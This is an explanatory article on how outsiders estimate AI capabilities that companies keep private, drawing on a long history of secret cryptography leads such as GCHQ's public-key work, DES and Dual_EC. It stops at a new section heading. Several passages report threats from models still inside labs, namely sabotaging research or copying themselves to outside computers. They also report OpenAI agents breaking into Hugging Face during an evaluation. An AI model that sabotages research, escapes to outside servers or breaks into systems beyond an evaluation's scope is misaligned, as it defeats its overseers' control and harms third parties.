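# How outsiders estimate AI capabilities that companies keep private

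## What AI companies keep private and why outsiders must estimate it

Estimating private AI capabilities means using partial evidence to work out what an AI model can do while only the company that built it can use it. These companies are mostly developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers, independent testers, regulators, journalists and rival companies make the estimates. They cannot run the model themselves, and often they do not know that it exists.

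Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on governing the practice, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it slightly more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and they acknowledge that outsiders have very little information about internal deployment.

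### From pretraining to release

Work on a large language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of documents and code. Outsiders can see some of what goes in, such as data centres, chip purchases and electricity, but not how well the training run went. The company judges that by tracking pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. Companies rarely share these figures, as Anthropic's chief science officer noted when he published his company's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

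The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scores well. Kaplan writes that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. One pretrained model can yield several versions, which may include a "helpful-only" model that complies with every request, including harmful ones. According to Stix and colleagues, companies use helpful-only models in research and do not offer them to the public. Outsiders learn almost nothing about this stage unless the company announces a result or an insider discloses something.

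Internal use can start at any point after that, even before the safeguards are in place. Engineers write code with the model and researchers run experiments with it. Statistics about this use occasionally become public. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an August 2025 essay by Acharya and Delaney in AI Frontiers, mentions that Google was already generating over a quarter of its new code with AI, and that its engineers had an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's proprietary data.

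Testing overlaps with internal use and is the first stage at which some outsiders get access to a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, examines some models before release under voluntary arrangements. Two independent organisations, the research group Epoch AI and the evaluator METR, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release, according to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*. Everyone else waits until the release, when the company publishes its own description of the model and anyone with an account can test it.

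The release lag is the time between when a company first has a model internally and when it releases that model to the public. For GPT-4, it was about six months. By the time a model is released, the company may well have a better one, so public tests show what the company could do earlier. The public-internal gap is the difference in capability between the company's best private model and its best public one. Researchers express it in benchmark points or months of progress.

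### Five things a company can hide

The most obvious thing AI companies keep private is an unreleased model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model that had performed at gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics competition for school students. Outsiders knew about this model because OpenAI had announced the result, but they didn't know how it would do on other tasks or what else the company had.

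A company can also keep private a stronger version of a model it sells. Its staff may use the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, more tools and access to the company's code and computers. Stix and colleagues point out that safeguards often reduce capability, which creates some pressure to weaken them for internal use. They call this speculative, since no public evidence shows what permissions internal systems have. If the internal version is stronger, even thorough tests of the public version will underestimate what the company can do.

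A company can get better results than its customers from the same model by using more computing power. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a customer who pays for one attempt will almost certainly see it fail, while a company that pays for 500 independent attempts has about a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The company still needs a way to recognise the right answer, so the method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run the code.

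Training methods are harder for outsiders to observe than models, but they can greatly reduce the computing power a model needs. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a small AI company, reported that its methods needed less than a tenth of the computing power behind the leading base models with downloadable weights. It also reported matching one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the computation, worth roughly $500,000. An observer who counted Magic's chips and applied the industry's usual ratio of chips to capability would have greatly underestimated what the company could do.

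Finally, a company can hide how much AI is speeding up its own research. AI research acceleration is how many times faster a company's models improve than they did in an earlier reference period. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, November 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Cruder measures also suggest a speedup but overstate it. Anthropic has said that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives comparable counts of experiments, agent use and lines of code changed.

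A hidden speed-up in a company's progress distorts outside estimates more than a hidden model does. If a company doubles its pace but still releases models six months after building them, its private models are ahead of its public ones by what used to be a year of progress. An outsider who knows the lag but assumes the old pace will estimate only half the real gap.

### Reasons for secrecy and for openness

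Competition is the best-documented reason AI companies keep information private. Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" market, in which the company that first automates its own researchers pulls away from the rest. In such a market, a company that sells access to its best model helps its competitors. Anthropic cited competition when it redacted, or removed material before publication from, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This was a high-access assessment, a study by an outside body to which the company shows non-public data. Anthropic had the right to make redactions, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to take out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic's own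 risk report of August 2026 also has a private version, which METR's staff read for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

Keeping a model private is also the surest way to prevent copying, because anyone who can query a public model can collect its answers in bulk and train a cheaper model to imitate them. Secrecy helps with security too, since a model is harder to steal if thieves don't know it exists. Companies may also delay a release for safety. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and held it until early 2024 while it worked on safeguards, a caution that Stix and colleagues commend. During such a delay, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is holding the model back to test it or to exploit it.

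Companies also have reasons to disclose information. Customers pay only for models they can use, investors want signs that their money is producing progress, and researchers prefer to join companies whose work they have heard about. These incentives reward companies for showing their successes, so voluntary disclosure tends to be flattering and incomplete. When the law requires disclosure, legislators rather than the company choose the subject.

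Some disclosures put the company at a disadvantage. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, disclosed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but judged that the need for shared safety measures across the industry outweighed this. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and said he was responding in kind. What a company keeps private therefore depends partly on what its rivals have already disclosed.

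### Loss, capability indices and time horizons

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, comes from a simple test. The company takes text that it kept out of the training data and cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it records the probability that the model had assigned to it from the preceding text alone. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

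loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. On OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these losses follow the usual convention (natural logarithms, counted per token), the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. These differences look small compared with the differences in what the models could do, and the loss alone doesn't show which abilities will appear at which value. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model, which Cotra and Denain (2026) left out of their trend line in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

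In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes two weaknesses of loss. It depends on the test text and how that text is split into tokens, so one company's loss is hard to compare with another's. It also covers only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress between them came from training after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives a clearer example, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

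Those scores look like values on a capability index, which compresses many benchmark results into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which governs how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. The expected score is

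score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. Epoch estimates all the values together from the available results, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4) show what the slope does:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
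| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |

If Lorica's two scores are on this scale, the formula gives about 2% on ARC-AGI for GPT-4o and about 68% for o3. Their losses would not have shown this difference.

Epoch AI warns that developers can inflate a model's index by tuning the model to the benchmarks. It also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field. This matters for private models, because some of them may be specialised. Anthropic runs its own version of the index, the AECI. The entry *Epoch AI* says the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

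A time horizon expresses a model's capability in hours of human work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success against task length. The time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the METR researchers behind the method, opens with Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure is how long people take, not how long the model works, and it does not mean that the model can do everything a person does in an afternoon. Such figures go out of date quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's later report on public models, that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting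 harder to measure. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

Outsiders can work out the index and the time horizon themselves for a public model, but they depend on the company for all three measures when the model is private.

### Why the question matters before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that a powerful model can put people at risk while it is still in the laboratory, even if they have never used it. This is a reason not to wait until the public can test a model. Most companies' safety policies at the time centred on tests before public release. METR accepted that such tests were needed, and that they made sense where the danger came from customers, but they did not address the risk from models still in the laboratory.

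An AI model can be dangerous before its release. Somebody may steal its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and this risk remains even if the company withdraws the model from sale and tells its staff to stop using it. Employees may misuse the model, and society has had no say in whether a few people should hold such a tool in secret. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, possibly during training. A test just before release comes too late for any of these risks. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security begins long before deployment.

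It therefore recommended forecasting capabilities before training, testing for dangerous ones before widespread internal use, disclosing them responsibly, and protecting whistleblowers. It did not call for companies to publish everything, and it acknowledged that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft. In early 2025, the risk from the models' own conduct could still be seen as conjecture. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident, which METR later investigated, involved no customers.

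Acharya and Delaney focus on national security. They argue that a foreign power could catch up with the leader by stealing an internal model, without a training run that costs close to a billion dollars and needs chips it may be unable to import. Stealing a public model would still leave it behind. They doubt that the companies' defences could prevent such a theft. Google had described the security of Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second of five levels set by the research organisation RAND, where the fifth is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers. They also worry that an internal model may be unreliable, because of sabotage or flaws in its training, and may pass its faults on to the successors it helps to build.

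Acharya and Delaney argue that the more a model helps with research, the stronger a company's reason to keep it from competitors, so the most capable systems become the hardest to oversee. This depends largely on whether the value of exclusive use outgrows the income from sales. So far it has not completely done so, and companies still release strong models while holding back stronger ones. OpenAI, for example, sells GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz calls a huge leap in pretraining over GPT-5.2, and has a more advanced model internally.

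Acharya and Delaney also see a use for the delay, which they call an "adaptation buffer". Makers of security software could use a new model while it is still private to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can buy anything as good. The buffer is of little use to a government or a hospital that learns what the model can do on the day it goes on sale.

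## Cryptography: secret leads that were later measured

Governments have long employed mathematicians to make and break codes in secret, and since the 1970s academics have worked on the same problems in public. Some of the secret work has since become public, along with the dates it was done. Cryptography is therefore one of the few fields where people can measure a secret lead (the time between a private discovery and the same discovery in public) and compare it with what outsiders believed at the time.

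The best-documented cases involve GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), its American counterpart. Most scientists want to publish first. As Ellis explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, government cryptographers instead have a reason to keep their work secret, because it loses value as adversaries learn about it. Agencies normally reveal a secret only when they can gain nothing more by keeping it.

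### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Before the 1970s, cryptographers assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. Distributing the keys was difficult for the armed forces, but James Ellis of GCHQ saw no point in looking for an alternative because it seemed impossible. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the recipient of a telephone call add noise to the line to mask the speaker's voice, then subtract it afterwards. The two parties needed no shared secret, because the recipient took part in the encryption. In January 1970, Ellis proved that written messages could in principle work the same way, although his proof relied on lookup tables far too large to build.

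Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends only their product, N. The sender turns the message M into

C = Mᴺ mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Someone who knows P and Q can easily reverse this, but working them out from a large N is extremely hard. With toy values of P = 5 and Q = 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. The recipient uses the two primes to work out which power undoes the encryption, here the fifth, and finds that 18⁵ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

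Malcolm Williamson wrote up a different scheme in January 1974 and later devised a simpler one for agreeing on a key. Both parties know a base x and a large modulus q. One chooses a secret number a and sends xᵃ mod q, and the other chooses a secret number b and sends xᵇ mod q. Each raises the number they received to their own secret power, so both arrive at xᵃᵇ mod q, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly calculate.

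Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea in June 1976 and the same key exchange in November. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. GCHQ disclosed its work only in December 1997, so for two decades the public believed the academics had been first. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reported that experts accepted GCHQ's claim. Diffie accepted it too, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

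GCHQ was more than six years ahead with the idea of public-key cryptography and more than three with RSA. Its lead on key exchange is harder to measure. Williamson wrote up that method on 10 August 1976, only about three months before Diffie and Hellman published theirs, but Ellis recalled that Williamson had thought of it much earlier. The estimated lead is therefore much shorter if it is based only on dated documents than if it relies on Ellis's memory.

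GCHQ's lead in the mathematics did not give it a similar lead in using it. Schneier argues that the agency never understood the significance of what it had. Soldiers receive their keys through the chain of command and rarely need to write securely to strangers, so they didn't have the problem that made public-key encryption valuable to businesses. GCHQ did not think of digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. Ellis acknowledged that nobody in the secret world had anticipated another public method, based on the knapsack problem. An outsider who had read the secret papers in 1975 could easily have overestimated what the agency was able to do.

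The NSA's reaction to the public discovery was weak evidence that the agency already knew the technique. In July 1977 an NSA employee, J. A. Meyer, warned the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers that such publications might break arms-export law. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in Stanford's magazine, quotes an internal NSA history according to which the agency "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified". But an agency that had never thought of the technique would also have feared losing access to foreign messages. Meyer's letter was also poor evidence of official alarm, since a Senate inquiry concluded that he had written it on his own initiative.

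### What IBM and the NSA knew about DES

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the mid-1970s, and the US government adopted it in 1977 to protect unclassified data. The NSA advised on the design. Outsiders suspected that the agency had weakened DES, and they focused on the key and the S-boxes.

The DES key is a string of 56 ones and zeros that controls the encryption. Anyone with enough computing power can try all 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 quadrillion, and each extra bit would double the work. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round uses the S-boxes, eight lookup tables that each replace six bits with four. The other steps in a round are simple enough to undo with algebra, so the security of the cipher depends on the numbers in these tables.

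IBM published the tables but would not explain how it had chosen the numbers. In September 1976, the government held a workshop on the design, summarised in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977). A designer told the participants that IBM's criteria coincided with some classified ones, and that the team had agreed not to publish them. One participant had analysed the tables and found no weakness, but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a "trap-door", a secret way in. Most of the others accepted the assurance that the structure made the cipher stronger.

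They were right, but the explanation didn't become public until the 1990s. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for breaking ciphers. Don Coppersmith, a member of the original IBM team, then disclosed that the designers had known the method by 1974. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), he explained how they had built the S-boxes to resist it.

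The attack compares two messages. The attacker doesn't know the key, so cannot follow either message through the cipher. But each round combines the key with both messages in the same way, so the key cancels out of the difference between them:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here ⊕ marks the bits in which two strings differ. The attacker can then follow the difference from round to round until it reaches an S-box, which may turn one input difference into several output differences. If one output difference is much more likely than the others, the attacker can guess it, and a run of correct guesses reveals parts of the key.

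IBM's designers chose tables in which any given input difference led to the same output difference in at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs, so an attacker's guess about the output difference would usually be wrong. They also arranged the connections between the tables so that an attacker would have to guess correctly for many tables at once. According to Coppersmith, the best remaining pattern survives two rounds with a probability of 35/8,192, or about 1 in 234. A practical attack has to cover twelve rounds, which takes six successes in a row, so the pattern holds about once in 160 trillion attempts. Biham and Shamir estimated that they would need roughly that many messages, all chosen by the attacker and encrypted by a machine with the secret key.

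IBM stayed silent because publishing its criteria would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, the company agreed that disclosure would weaken the American advantage in cryptography. The lead lasted about 16 years. Many outsiders took the silence and the strange tables as signs of a hidden weakness, but the tables actually made the cipher stronger.

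The cipher itself was better evidence than the silence. In 1976, Hellman and several colleagues worked out some of the design criteria by studying the tables. In 1990, Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* described an attack that could break an eight-round version in minutes on a personal computer and a 15-round version faster than trying every key, but could not yet do so for the full 16 rounds. The cipher's resistance to an attack that was unpublished when it was designed strongly suggested that its designers had known about the attack.

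The designers of DES had not known about every attack. Mitsuru Matsui later found linear cryptanalysis, which is related to differential cryptanalysis but needed less data. Coppersmith wrote that a stricter rule for the S-boxes would have protected better against it, but that as far as he could remember the team had not used one.

Suspicions about the key were largely justified. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA had not tampered with the design but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. The following year the agency's director, Bobby Inman, publicly called the allegation that it had weakened DES "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs writes that declassified documents later showed this to be misleading at best. The NSA had tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. This made an exhaustive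 search 256 times easier than with a 64-bit key, and the NSA's preferred length would have made it 65,536 times easier.

Diffie had predicted something like this from the agency's motives alone. In his *Foreword to Cracking DES* (1998), he recalled reasoning in 1974 that the NSA would not want a national standard it could not read, but would be terribly embarrassed if caught endorsing a weak one. When the government published the design in March 1975, he thought the agency had solved this problem with a sound cipher that had few enough keys for a well-funded adversary to search them all. Nobody could accuse the agency of hiding a flaw.

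### The unexplained change to SHA

In May 1993, the US government adopted the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), a 160-bit hash function designed by the NSA. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. People sign the fingerprint instead of the file, so the system fails if someone can find a collision, two files with the same fingerprint. Finding one should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts for a good 160-bit function.

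Less than a year later, in a release of 22 April 1994, NIST, the US standards agency, announced that it would change the algorithm. It disclosed that the NSA had found a "minor flaw" but gave no details, and described the existing version as still extremely reliable. The Federal Register (1995) notice of the new version, SHA-1, describes a single added operation that shifts bits to the left, and gives no reason for it beyond improved security.

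Schneier (1994), an independent cryptographer, blamed the flaw on haste. He pointed out that the NSA had adapted an academic design, MD4, and announced the result only two years after MD4 appeared, whereas it claimed to have spent five years on a secret cipher of its own. He could not tell how serious the flaw was.

*Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, published by the French researchers Chabaud and Joux in 1998, describes a theoretical attack on the original version of SHA. The attack needs about 2⁶¹ steps, roughly half a million times fewer than an attack should need. SHA begins by expanding each block of a message from 16 words to 80. In the original version, this expansion never mixes bits in different positions, so it splits into 32 identical small problems. Each has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can check them all for changes that cancel out later. The shift added in SHA-1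 mixes the bit positions, which makes the attack useless.

The NSA's lead was therefore at least four years. It may have been longer, because nobody outside the NSA knows whether the agency had found the same attack or a better one. *Collisions of SHA-0 and Reduced SHA-1* (2005) describes the 1998 result as only a partial explanation of the withdrawal.

Outsiders did better here than with DES because the NSA had to correct a public standard. They therefore knew that a flaw existed and could compare the two versions to see where to look, but they still needed four years to find it.

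### The collision method in Flame

Flame was espionage software that researchers discovered on computers in the Middle East in May 2012. It spread by posing as a Windows update, which required a forged digital signature. The forgery relied on a chosen-prefix collision in MD5, an older hash function. In this attack, someone chooses two different files, such as a harmless one and a harmful one, and adds calculated data to each until the function gives both the same fingerprint. A signature on the harmless file is then also valid for the harmful one.

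Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, had helped develop this kind of attack and at first assumed that Flame's makers had used the version he published in June 2009. His forensic software showed that they had used an unknown variant, which he judged to require "world-class cryptanalysis". In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens later used the forged signature in a copy of Flame to deduce much more about the method, including details that its makers never disclosed.

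The date of the secret discovery is a guess. eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort* reported Stevens's reasoning that the variant was probably in development before June 2009, because someone with access to his published attack would have had little need to invent another. Flame's makers would then have kept the variant secret for about three years. Their lead over the public was not necessarily that long, because academics already had the same capability by a different method. Stevens and his colleagues had used a chosen-prefix collision in 2008 to break the security of encrypted websites.

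### Estimating what the NSA could afford

In several cases, outsiders tried to work out an agency's abilities before any disclosure. Their simplest method was to calculate the cost of an attack and ask whether the agency could afford it.

Diffie first estimated that a $650 million machine could find a DES key in a week. By the time he and Hellman published in 1977, they had reduced this to $20 million and a day. Other estimates differed widely. Participants at the 1976 workshop heard an estimate of at least $72 million for a machine that could not be ready before 1990. One participant put the cost at $200 million and predicted that nobody would ever build such a machine.

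Later designs showed the attack was practical. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research, a Canadian telecommunications laboratory, designed a machine that would cost under $1 million and find a key every three hours. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for about $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours, according to the lecture notes *Brute Force Attacks on DES*.

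It is harder to tell whether $20 million was right for the 1970s, because the answer depends heavily on how fast costs fell. On Wiener's figures, a machine that found one key a day would have cost about $125,000 in 1993. Some participants in the 1976 workshop expected costs to fall tenfold every five years. At that rate, the same machine would have cost about $310 million in 1976, and the sceptics were closer. If the tenfold fall took seven years instead of five, the machine would have cost about $34 million, roughly a ninth as much, and Diffie and Hellman were closer.

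A superpower could afford even $200 million, so all the estimates supported the conclusion that the US government could eventually build the machine if it wanted to, but none could establish that it had done so.

Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues applied the same reasoning in 2015 with Logjam, an attack on the key exchange that Williamson, Diffie and Hellman had invented. They noticed that a huge number of internet servers used the same few 1024-bit primes as their modulus q. Most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that work once and then read many connections with little extra computation. *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?*, by members of the team, estimated that a machine able to break one such prime a year would cost a few hundred million dollars. Breaking the most common prime would expose connections to 18% of the million most popular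 encrypted websites. Breaking a second would expose connections to 66% of the servers for virtual private networks (VPNs), which companies use to protect remote access.

LinuxSecurity's *How the NSA can break trillions of encrypted web and VPN connections* compared the machine's $300 million cost with a budget of about $11 billion a year, of which it would take less than 3%. The attack would be affordable and the reward very large, but the same would be true of many projects that an agency never undertakes.

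Adrian and colleagues therefore also examined documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described the agency's attacks on VPNs. They read the documents closely and found them "consistent with" the NSA having broken such a prime. This is a careful claim, since an agency that had stolen keys or broken into the equipment might leave similar documents. The announcement of a talk on CCC's *Logjam* page, from the same year, went further and described the NSA as "likely exploiting" the weakness. It presented one possible explanation as the probable one without giving a reason for ruling out the others.

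### Reading the NSA's motives

Outsiders cannot use cost estimates to detect a secret that costs almost nothing to keep. In 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson warned at a conference that a government-approved method of generating random numbers might contain a back door. Encryption programs use random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages.

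The method, Dual_EC_DRBG, uses two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step it multiplies both by the same hidden number. The result for Q provides the output, and the result for P determines the next hidden state. Anyone who made Q by multiplying P by a secret number k could use k to convert the output into the next state and predict all later output. The standard did not explain where P and Q came from. Shumow and Ferguson had shown that a back door was possible, but they could not show that anyone had k.

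In September 2013, the New York Times reported from the Snowden documents that the NSA had put a back door in the standard. Outsiders had had reasonable grounds to doubt this. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, recall that the generator was roughly 1,000 times slower than the alternatives, so hardly anyone seemed likely to use it and a back door would have been almost worthless. But in December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had secretly paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products, so customers could end up using it without choosing it.

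A leak confirmed the warning six years later. Mathematics alone could not have confirmed it, because a pair of points looks the same whether or not the person who chose it knows k. Koblitz and Menezes think that without Snowden, outsiders would probably never have learned that the NSA knew k.

For two decades, the NSA had encouraged people to replace RSA with elliptic-curve cryptography, which gives the same protection with shorter keys. In August 2015, it advised those who had not yet switched to save their money and wait for new systems that could resist quantum computers. Many cryptographers wondered whether the agency had broken elliptic curves or RSA, or knew that a quantum computer was close.

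Koblitz and Menezes tested these theories against other evidence. The NSA's work on a quantum computer belonged to a $79.7 million programme, a very small part of its budget, so they doubted that one was close. They also doubted that the agency could break elliptic curves, since it had recommended them for American government use and a mathematical weakness would eventually be available to Russia and China too. The Dual_EC back door did not carry that risk because only someone with k could use it. Finally, they thought it implausible that outsiders had missed a general weakness after so many years of work. That argument looks weaker since Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

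Koblitz and Menezes also used a calculation to test a suspicion that the NSA had chosen weak curves for a public standard in the 1990s. The procedure for generating the curves was partly random, so the agency would have had to keep trying until it found a weak one. If it could make about 2⁴⁸ attempts, about 2²⁰⁹ weak curves would have to exist for it to expect to find one. Academics seemed very unlikely to have overlooked such a large family. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange later described a cleverer search that would succeed with far fewer weak curves. In an update, Koblitz and Menezes accepted that they had overstated the difficulty, but calculated that the search needed at least 2⁸⁶ operations, almost certainly too many for the NSA in 1997. Their conclusion still held, but by a smaller margin, because they had underestimated how inventive the agency might be.

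The NSA had dropped a 256-bit curve from its recommendations and kept a 384-bit one, which could have hinted at a secret attack. With the best practical public attack, the work grows with the square root of the number of points on the curve, so a 256-bit curve gives 128 bits of security. If the agency knew of an attack whose work grew only with the cube root, it would need 384 bits for the same protection, which is the size it kept. Koblitz and Menezes considered this possible and cited the unexplained change to SHA as a precedent. But the NSA might have wanted a larger margin against known attacks.

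They gave more weight to how the announcement came about. Staff at NIST, and even researchers in the NSA's defensive branch, had not expected it, which suggested that the reasons were not mainly technical. The agency may have wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves after the Dual_EC scandal. Bernstein (2015) similarly suggested that the NSA wanted to look good. Neither theory has been confirmed to nearly the extent that the Dual_EC warning was.

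### Evidence that the agencies were not far ahead

Skipjack offers a partial test of the belief, encouraged by the DES and GCHQ cases, that secret agencies are always many years ahead. The NSA designed this cipher for the Clipper chip, a government-backed encryption device of the 1990s. It kept the cipher secret and claimed to have spent five years on it. Schneier guessed in 1994 that Skipjack resembled DES, reasoning that the NSA must have expected someone to take the chips apart and would not have put its best ideas in them.

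The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. It was a block cipher of a broadly familiar kind, with an 80-bit key and 32 rounds. Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov soon found a theoretical attack on a 31-round version. The one-round margin might mean that the NSA knew exactly how many rounds it needed, or that academics had nearly caught up. Neither reading suggests that the agency had mathematics outsiders could not understand. But if Schneier was right about the NSA's caution, Skipjack reveals little about the agency's best work.

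The Snowden documents cover more of the NSA's activities. Koblitz and Menezes relied on published reports and on conversations with people who had seen the documents, and found no evidence that the agency was ahead of outsiders at factoring large numbers or attacking elliptic curves. A Washington Post article based on the documents also reported that the agency was no closer than other scientists to building a quantum computer. The agency was strong at breaking into equipment, exploiting poor implementations and weakening standards. Koblitz and Menezes thought its hackers might be the best in the world, but that it was not superior at attacking the basic mathematics.

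This is consistent with the Logjam argument, which requires only a public method and an unusually large computer, not secret mathematics. The documents also cannot rule out a mathematical breakthrough, because an agency would show one to as few people as possible, and a contractor might never have come across it.

### The measured leads and the missing ones

Each lead in the table runs from the earliest date of the secret discovery to the first public discovery. The last column gives the year the public learned of the insiders' earlier knowledge.

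| Discovery | Known in secret | Found in public | Secret lead | Insiders' knowledge revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 years | 1997 |
| RSA-type encryption | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years | 1997 |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange | Between January 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 0.3 to 2.8 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | About 16 years | 1994 |
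| Weakness in the original SHA | April 1994 or earlier | August 1998 | At least 4 years | 1994 (existence only) |
| Flame's MD5 variant | Probably before June 2009 | 2012, from the malware | About 3 years | 2012 |
| Knapsack encryption | Not before the public | October 1977 | None | – |
| Digital signatures | Not at GCHQ | 1976 | None at GCHQ | – |

The public often learned about a lead long after it had ended. Academics had caught up with all three of GCHQ's discoveries by April 1977, but outsiders could not have measured GCHQ's lead for another twenty years.

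These figures are a poor guide to the leads that exist today, because the table can include only discoveries that are no longer secret. Suppose an agency made ten discoveries in 1990, and outsiders needed five years to match half of them and fifty years to match the rest. A historian in 2026 would know about only the first five and would calculate an average lead of five years, although the true average would be 27.5 years. The longest leads are the most likely to be missing, so the 16-year lead for differential cryptanalysis is a lower bound on how long a secret lead can last.

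Agencies also choose which methods to reveal and where to use them. GCHQ published its history after the methods had become common knowledge. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer quoted by Network Computing on Flame, could think of no other unpublished code-breaking method used in a working attack, outside espionage and war. He would have expected intelligence agencies to be very reluctant to expose one in malware that others could capture and study. The Flame method may have become public because its owners considered it expendable, and they may have kept better methods off computers that outsiders could examine.

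The table probably leaves out many leads of zero, which would make the agencies look worse, as well as the longest leads. An agency has little reason to announce that it failed to think of something, and Ellis mentioned one such case, the knapsack method, only in passing. Nobody knows how many other public discoveries surprised the agencies.

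## Weapons programmes and private firms: estimates that were too low or too high

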